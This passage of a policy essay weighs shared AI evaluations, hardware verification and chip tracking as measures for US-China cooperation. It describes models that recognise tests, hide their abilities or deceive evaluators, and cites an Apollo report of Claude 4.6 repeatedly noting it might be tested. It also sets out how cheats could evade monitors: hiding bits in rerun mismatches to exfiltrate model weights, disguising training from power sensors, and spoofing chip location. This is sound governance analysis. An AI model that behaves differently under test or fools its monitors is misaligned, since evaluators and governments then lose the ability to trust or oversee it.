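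The official US-China route is the dialogue agreed in September, which Bessent expects to include a comparison of testing methods. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the comparison is to cover best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, and the talks are also to include human oversight. "Best practices" could mean anything from a slide presentation to a joint experiment. A sensible first result would be a shared report format, since NAAIMES members have already worked out most of one and it contains no secrets.

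### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent goes through 300 trials without doing anything dangerous. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for higher failure rates it is even lower. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%.

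A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row shows the number of runs Korea and Singapore each did per model. Even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 37. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. An agent that barely met this standard and did ten million jobs a day could fail a thousand times a day.

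Running that many trials is practical for short questions with automatic grading, but much harder for tasks that take an agent hours and that a person has to check. The trials also have to resemble real use and differ from one another, because running one scenario 30,000 times shows very precisely how the agent behaves in that scenario but very little about how it behaves in others.

### Models that behave differently under test

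The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it would outside them. Suppose instead that it recognises some tests, behaves perfectly in those, and fails at its real-world rate in the others. Its test failure rate is then its real-world rate multiplied by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. After 300 clean trials, evaluators know only that the test failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent recognises 90% of tests, its real-world rate could be almost 10%. If it recognises 99%, its real-world rate could be almost 100%. If it recognises every test, evaluators learn no more about its real-world rate from 30,000 clean trials than from 300.

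AI agents can often tell that they are being tested. In the network's agent exercise, the tasks contained email addresses like bob@example.com and websites hosted on the evaluators' own machine, and agents tended to assume that the situation was artificial. Korea and Singapore responded by using realistic names and web domains and having a second AI model play the user. This made the tests more convincing, but the simulated user sometimes invented details and misled the agent.

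Bengio and colleagues describe a more serious case. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the likelihood of being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. NAAIMES warns that a model may also notice a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. When a model does voice its suspicion, the network wants evaluators to report this alongside the results and discuss how it affects their validity.

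Evaluators can remove clues that reveal a test, watch for suspicious behaviour during it, and search transcripts for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. None of these methods shows how a model would behave if it were sure that nobody was watching.

International sharing can make the problem worse. Once evaluators publish a test, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher than their abilities warrant and may also recognise the test more easily. A well-known international standard test would be especially vulnerable to this. So governments should share their methods widely but keep most of their tasks private, even from each other.

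### What shared tests are worth at each difficulty level

If alignment is easy, evaluations mostly measure what people could do with a model, and the model doesn't try to hide its abilities. Shared tests are then very useful. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons, and they estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability that American evaluators find in a closed model may therefore be available to anyone within a year, perhaps in a Chinese model. If the US government complained about such a model and the Chinese government thought the complaint was really about trade, a test that both had accepted beforehand could settle the dispute. The main drawback is that a country that is ahead may give away some of its testing expertise.

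If alignment is moderately hard, tests find failures that researchers can still fix. A second country's evaluators are valuable because they make different mistakes. The mismatch between the Korean and Singaporean scores showed both institutes how much their own choices had affected the results.

If alignment is hard, evaluators may catch a model deceiving them. If two rival countries both reproduced that evidence, it would be about the best possible argument for a binding limit. But evaluators may also certify a model that has learned to hide what it would do. Nobody can say in advance which is more likely, and it may depend on how early testing starts, since weaker models are worse at hiding.

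### The charge of false reassurance

Critics can fairly argue that shared evaluations would be worse than none in the hardest cases. A company with a good score will want to release its model, and officials will find it hard to refuse. A score endorsed by two rival governments would be even more persuasive, though both may have used the same flawed test. This worry has some basis, since NAAIMES presents its guide as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI. That aim is reasonable for a customer-service bot but a poor starting point for judging a system that might be deceiving its evaluators.

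But developers already test their models and cite the results. If governments don't build a better science of evaluation, they will have to rely on the companies' tests, which have the same weaknesses and a conflict of interest. The Asterisk essay predicts that evaluations will keep missing misalignment, but it still supports independent audits. It recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, whatever its scores.

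A better answer to the critics is that failing a test is stronger evidence of danger than passing it is of safety. A model that hacks into a realistic copy of a bank has shown that it can, unless it exploited a flaw in the test, which a transcript will usually reveal. A model that doesn't hack in may be unable to, may have had poor prompts, or may be hiding its ability. Governments can therefore treat a bad result as a reason to stop without treating a good one as permission to go ahead. A developer whose model passes would still have to contain it, monitor it and explain what would happen if the tests were wrong.

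Shared evaluation is low-regret at every level of alignment difficulty if that rule is in place. Otherwise, the critics are probably right about the case where alignment is hard. Any company that has just passed an expensive test will dislike the rule, so governments would do well to agree on it before a particular model is waiting for release.

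## Developing ways to verify an agreement before one exists

If a government reports that its country's newest model passed an agreed safety test, the report doesn't prove that anyone ran the test on that model. Most tools for verifying such claims are still designs or laboratory prototypes, and some would take years to build.

An agreement might depend on claims like these:

- A data centre is not carrying out a large training run.
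- A reported evaluation is authentic, meaning that evaluators ran it on the stated model and got the stated result.
- The model that a company has deployed is the one that the evaluators tested.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's claims. It assumes that a cheater would be a well-funded state able to run any code on its own chips.

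Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into confirming that declared work is what the operator says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared work. An operator could describe every job in its log truthfully and still be running one that isn't in the log. The undeclared work might also be in a secret data centre, which is mainly a problem for compute tracking.

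### Chips that certify their own work

A chip could vouch for an evaluation by issuing a workload certificate:

1. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is an approved version.
2. It loads the model and the test into a protected area, where only code that both governments have approved can run and neither can read the other's secrets.
3. It computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the model changes.
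4. It runs the test and signs a certificate containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, using a secret key stored in the chip.

The chips that later serve the model to customers also issue certificates. If the hash is the same, the verifier knows that the deployed model is the one the evaluators tested, without ever having seen the model.

Nvidia already sells chips with a protected area of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand the most capable states. Anyone who extracts the secret key can forge certificates. Governments also have to trust the manufacturer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a chip by altering only the trace chemicals in its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible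 to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into advanced chips that two rival states could both trust.

### Recording the traffic and rerunning samples

Network taps don't require the verifier to trust the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, and Cankaya's system overview explains how a full check would work:

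1. The tap hashes all the data going in and out and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original data, with a log of which hashes belong to which job.
3. The verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data into a sealed set of computers on its own site. If the data doesn't match the hashes, the operator has failed the check.
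5. The sealed computers run the job again from the same inputs and compare the outputs.
6. They check whether the agreement allowed the job. It might, for instance, allow inference (running a finished model) but not training.
7. A short verdict leaves the site, and the data stays.

The operator can't tidy up its records afterwards, because the verifier already has the hashes before it chooses which ones to check.

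AI work is hard to rerun exactly because chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. The operator therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. If verifiers tolerate small mismatches instead, a cheat can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. In the worst case, a cheat could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days.

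The tap also doesn't prevent secret work inside the data centre. It only makes the results hard to get out, which helps little if the whole result is a short answer.

### How many reruns are enough

If an operator has falsified a share f of its declared work and the verifier reruns n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of catching at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the work is false and the verifier reruns 300 pieces, that chance is about 95%.

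| Pieces rerun | Chance of catching 1% falsified | Chance of catching 0.1% falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so 300 reruns are as informative for a huge data centre as for a small one. But in a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 1% of the work is the work of 1,000 chips. If those chips spent a year on training at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the 10²⁶ above which the US government for a time required companies to report a model. A verifier enforcing a cap of 10²⁵ would have to catch shares smaller than 1%.

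The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- The operator can't predict which pieces the verifier will choose.
- The pieces are equally large. Otherwise a cheat could put a whole training run into one enormous piece that the verifier would probably never pick.
- A rerun always exposes a false piece. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching the cheat would fall from 95% to 78%.
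- Honest work always passes. If one honest piece in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, 300 reruns would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.
- The log covers everything the chips did, because reruns can't expose a job that nobody declared.

Cankaya argues that imperfect checks can still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since it has to escape detection every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This argument is reasonable for small violations, but a government that expected one secret training run to give it a decisive lead might accept a high risk of being caught.

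Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed computers. They let an operator prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. But they are slow. In a test Cankaya cites, proving one pass of a fairly small model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single chip. At that rate, 300 proofs would take the chip almost three days.

### Measuring electricity to find undeclared work

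Chips report their own power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy, but the detection rate fell to 43% against the best disguise. An operator could also cheat by replaying old readings, because the operator's own software reports them.

A sensor outside a chip can help verify what the chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart 97% of the time. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly pauses to update the model, which produces a recognisable dip in power. They also tried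 four ways of disguising training as inference. Their detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on them. The fourth, which mixes small updates into a lot of ordinary inference, escaped detection more often until they added a rule that looked for the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an idea from Scher and Thiergart's report. Inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

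A cheat could also tamper with the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When training made up only about 5% of the recordings Kimpson used for this, the monitor missed the best-hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms on honest work, so nobody would have noticed that it had failed. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

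Finding out how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising what kind of work it was. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, it was 116% of the most the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chips can do twice as many operations per second in a simpler format, and because the energy used per operation varies with the format and the data. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement restricted the operator in other ways, the figure fell to 5.9% at best, which would equal the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

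Limiting the connections between chips might be simpler than measuring their power. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the rest. Text can get through the slow links, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training can't, so a big training run becomes impractical. Verifying this limit needs inspectors but no access to anyone's code. The limit will work less well if researchers keep finding ways to train models over slow connections.

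### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can do checks that sensors can't, such as counting chips, looking for cables that bypass the taps, and taking a suspicious part to a laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven use on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work.

A secret training run also needs staff, any of whom might report it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that a programme's success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A government that controls its press and courts could make reporting very dangerous, so a programme would have to protect informants from that government.

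### Why six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | Reveals most about what the chips did | States may not trust the suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data and compare it with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
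| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work, partly rerun, accounts for the total | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Almost ready to use | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
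| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | A government can act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They want several because a cheat who finds a flaw in one would still have to get past the others. If each of the six layers had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a cheat would escape all six less than 2% of the time.

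However, the layers are only "largely independent". Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so one flaw in those computers could defeat both. A government that frightened its AI workers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Intelligence agencies are the most independent of the other layers, which makes them valuable even though their evidence is the hardest to share.

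### What has to start early

Scher and Thiergart list the mechanisms that governments couldn't produce quickly in a crisis, however much they wanted to.

| Mechanism | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| A secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including the time to replace most existing chips |
| Chips that can run models but can't practically train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
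| A data centre that both governments trust | Possibly years of joint work |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years |

Tracking of chips and the chip supply chain would also start early, and inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) are similarly hopeful that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. They expect much less success with AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe.

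Cankaya's design is meant to shorten the wait. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, would run the same checks and have to agree before any verdict left the building. The two governments would therefore need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as optical splitters, which are essentially fused strands of glass. Cankaya hopes to deploy the system in weeks or months using mostly off-the-shelf components. That is optimistic, because the working draft still lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions.

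### Prototypes and money in 2026

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* links this work to the 28 July request by leading figures at the major AI developers that the American government support tools to pace AI development.

Another company, Lucid Computing, is preparing its verification equipment for deliberate attacks. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes its 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using 16 H100 chips that also do ordinary work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will try to defeat it without showing Lucid their plan first, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails. Lucid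 admits that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the whole field, the basic algorithms have made good progress, but work on physical security, installing taps securely and securing the computers used for reruns is not on track. No one has started testing rerunning systems against attacks. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate, secure processors that can be added to existing chips would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029 if serious work on them began now.

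Philanthropists have paid for some of the research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a funding round for secure add-on hardware, backed by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Longview's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million. These sums can pay for prototypes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But making equipment for every large data centre would need money from governments or the AI industry.

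### Keeping verification from becoming espionage

An operator has good reason to fear a rival's tap on its cables. Cankaya proposes giving the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so that the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the message contains nothing else. The operator's own equipment then sends the message on, which removes signals hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier gets a copy of that output to confirm that the operator hasn't changed the message.

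The sealed computers are riskier because verifier-controlled equipment inside them handles the operator's models and customer data. A malicious device could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately failed, so the two governments would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Human inspectors could leak far more. Scher and Thiergart suggest making inspectors with access to code live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets they know are out of date. If AI is advancing quickly, that might take months or a couple of years.

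Verification research can also help spies, because thieves could use a better power probe developed for inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that most earlier work on physical signals from chips was about attacks, such as recovering a model's structure or its users' text.

Even so, American and Chinese researchers could do much of this work together. They could agree on a design, build their own versions, and attack each other's. For this they could use older chips and, as with shared evaluations, models that anyone can download. Amodo cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum viable product and were discussing diplomatic and scientific links between countries.

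In joint attack tests, each government has a reason to keep its best attack secret. It can practise on a copy of the equipment at home and save what it learns for cheating later. Joint tests would still let the governments fix the flaws that either side was willing to reveal, and independent attackers hired from other countries could find some of the rest.

### Narrow misuse rules and a halt

If alignment is easy, governments will mostly want to verify rules against misuse. They might require tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before it is widely released, or forbid using approved models for fraud. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A model uses about as much power to write a scam as to help with homework, so power meters can't distinguish the two. Somebody, or more likely another AI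 system, has to read samples of the text, which makes verification most intrusive when the danger is lowest.

If alignment is moderately hard, governments might allow only models that have passed agreed tests. Certificates and reruns could both show that a data centre was running an allowed model. Cankaya also suggests requiring models to reason in a form people can read, and inspectors could check compliance with the same recorded evidence.

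If alignment is hard enough to justify a halt, inspectors need to know whether anyone is training a large model, but they don't need to read anyone's conversations. Missing one run could be disastrous, and the limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that reaching the same ability takes about a third as much computing power each year, so after two years a run a ninth of the size could be just as dangerous. Later estimates of progress are faster. Proof that an evaluation was authentic would also be of little use if the model had deceived the evaluators.

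Research into these tools is low-regret however hard alignment turns out to be, because it costs little and can be done without using secret models. Installing them is a bigger commitment. Cankaya wants to keep their cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraints could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They would use it only for very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

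### Whether anyone will use it

Sceptics can reasonably object that engineers are building tools for a treaty that no government is negotiating. One answer is to find immediate uses for the tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes developing some of them to enforce American export controls, which would also test them for later agreements. But China objects to those controls and might not accept a device as neutral if it was first used to enforce them. Starting with domestic regulation would be less divisive, since a government could use many of the same methods to check its own companies.

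Demand for verification could also appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect tomorrow, governments would have inspectors, whistleblowers and spies, but no proven technical system. Spending money on unused research would be a small loss compared with waiting years for equipment after both governments had agreed to a halt.

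The objection is more persuasive as a warning against building the wrong tools. A system for proving that chips are only running models won't help much if negotiators want to know which model is on them. Amodo has asked companies and governments to say which claims matter most to them. Washington and Beijing could answer that question in their AI dialogue with almost no effort and without agreeing to any limit.

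## Tracking the chips and computing power used for AI

Any agreement that limits AI training needs a fairly complete count of the world's AI chips, because a government could open every declared data centre to inspectors and still train a dangerous model on chips it hadn't declared. Compute tracking is also the most contested of the five measures, because the United States wants much of the same information to keep its best chips out of China.

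### From the factory to the training run

A full tracking system would have five steps:

1. Manufacturers register each chip under a unique identity as it leaves the factory.
2. Sellers record every change of owner, including resale and scrapping.
3. A regulator regularly confirms that the chip is where the register places it.
4. Owners report clusters (groups of chips linked to work as one machine) above a certain size.
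5. Developers report training runs that use more than a set number of operations.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor, while a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so looking for a single large building may no longer be enough to find them.

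The first two steps are record-keeping on a daunting scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which nobody can do for millions of chips. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

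By one estimate Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators happened to discover. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the likely routes, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

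### Locating a chip by timing its replies

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how the secret key stored in an advanced AI chip can also help a verifier check where the chip is. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and starts a clock. The chip sends back a reply signed with its key, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

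A server can limit where a chip could be by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds has come from at most 200 km away. A chip in Singapore could answer a server there that fast, but a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several servers can narrow the area further by combining their distance estimates. Manufacturers could add this location check to existing chips through a software update, and engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

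A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be busy or the owner may have added a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence" because timing can show that a chip is near an approved server but not that it is outside a forbidden country. Regulators can accept this limitation if the owner has the burden of proof. An inspector would then visit any chip that repeatedly failed to reply quickly.

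In principle, a cheat could make a distant chip look close in two ways. One is to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem. The other is to have a nearby device answer for the chip, which works if nothing ties the timed reply to a particular chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests a remedy for rented chips that can't use a built-in key. It ties the reply to a fingerprint made of tiny timing differences inside the chip, which a stand-in device doesn't reproduce. The method located one recent Nvidia chip to within 44 km and an older one, with fewer servers nearby, to within 270 km.

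CSET compared timing against GPS, inventory software, and inspections done in person, by post and by video. Only timing and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to qualify. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. It still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results. One reason is that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

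Someone may be able to cheat without moving the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would pass the location check whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China.

### How much computing a threshold catches

The last two steps require governments to choose numbers. Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. The cluster then performs

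10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would complete 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 10²⁶ in about 289 days. A developer with 50,000 of these chips could reach 10²⁶ in 58 days, so reports of large clusters give governments some notice of who could soon cross a training threshold.

The reporting thresholds for training runs and for clusters have to be consistent. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and of clusters with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. The 10,000-chip cluster has a top speed of 10¹⁹ operations a second, so its owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though it could pass the training threshold in under ten months.

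Thresholds also age as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would soon take far fewer:

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
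|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1,670 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 days | 46 |

Scher and Thiergart were already worried that a cheat could combine several sites of about 5,000 chips each. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, a few dozen servers in one room could do the same work. This estimate is rough, but even at the threefold rate Scher and Thiergart used, reaching that point would take only about 15 months longer.

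A threshold meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. If the aim is instead to identify the most advanced models of the day, the threshold could in theory stay the same or even rise, because developers are also spending more.

In practice, a fixed threshold has trouble with the second purpose too. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders could not have corrected for this, because public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models have typically been too high.

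Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. That supports counting chips, even though better algorithms weaken the case for counting the operations in one training run. A government could require reports from anyone who controls a large amount of computing power, whatever they do with it, and use evaluations to decide which models need attention. It could instead lower the training threshold every year, but after a few years university departments would have to report too.

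### American law and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring tracking for exported chips. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three bills is law yet. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. According to Legis1, a House committee had approved the act 42 to 0, and the department would have 180 days to impose the first requirements.

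The act leaves open how strict the tracking would be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as the options. A company's own statement is much easier to fake than the other two.

The Commerce Department has tried to close the gap that location checks leave. Under a rule in force since 19 November, data centres in third countries need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. American officials have sometimes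 used cruder enforcement methods, such as hiding tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report relayed by Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Nvidia also announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that reports what the chips are and where they are (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and its signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

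The announcement weakens one objection to the Chip Security Act, that its tracking requirements may not be feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", but Nvidia has not confirmed the remark. Still, reporting a chip's location is much easier than preventing a foreign intelligence agency from faking the report.

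### Why Beijing objects

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia not to put tracking features in its chips and have raised concerns about "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia shares some of these concerns because foreign customers who fear American control may buy elsewhere. In August 2025, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

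Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that neither timing a chip's responses nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. That is correct, but the worry that tracking will turn into control remains. When Foster first described a tracking bill in 2025, he also planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act forbade features that disable a chip without due process, but left open whether to add more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, after a study. A Chinese buyer could reasonably expect that study to recommend such measures.

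Besides the Chip Security Act, the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and place new limits on the machines that make advanced chips. Beijing can hardly treat tracking as a neutral safety measure when it is part of the same law.

### The case for starting now

The best argument for tracking compute now is that governments can't easily start later. If they decided in 2029 that alignment was hard and that they needed a halt, they would have to find chips that had changed hands for years without any record. The gap in records is already serious. If all 450,000 smuggled chips were in one cluster, and each was as fast as the chips in the example above, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a week. The chips are actually scattered and vary in speed, but a halt that overlooked them would be much less effective.

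If alignment is easy, the same register helps the police find stolen chips and shows who could train a dangerous model. It might also make trade freer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that officials who can't locate exported chips must either restrict sales broadly or accept a lot of smuggling, and that tracking would let them approve more exports. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checking how customers use their chips could replace bans on whole countries, which also block harmless uses. Chinese companies would benefit if Washington offered to loosen its restrictions in return for such monitoring.

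### The case against calling it no-regret

The strongest objection is that alignment may be easy, in which case what matters most is who builds transformative AI first. A Chinese official who believes this would see the American system as a device that reports to a rival's regulators, helps them enforce a ban and gives them a map of facilities to sabotage in a war. The official would prefer no tracking at all, so the American system fails the no-regret test for China.

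Tracking could also backfire if alignment is hard. Buyers who distrust tracked American chips have a reason to buy or build others, which no American register would cover. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are already becoming a weaker point of control, partly because developers adapt their algorithms and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. If tracking speeds up this decline, inspectors verifying a future halt might know less about the world's chips than they would have without tracking.

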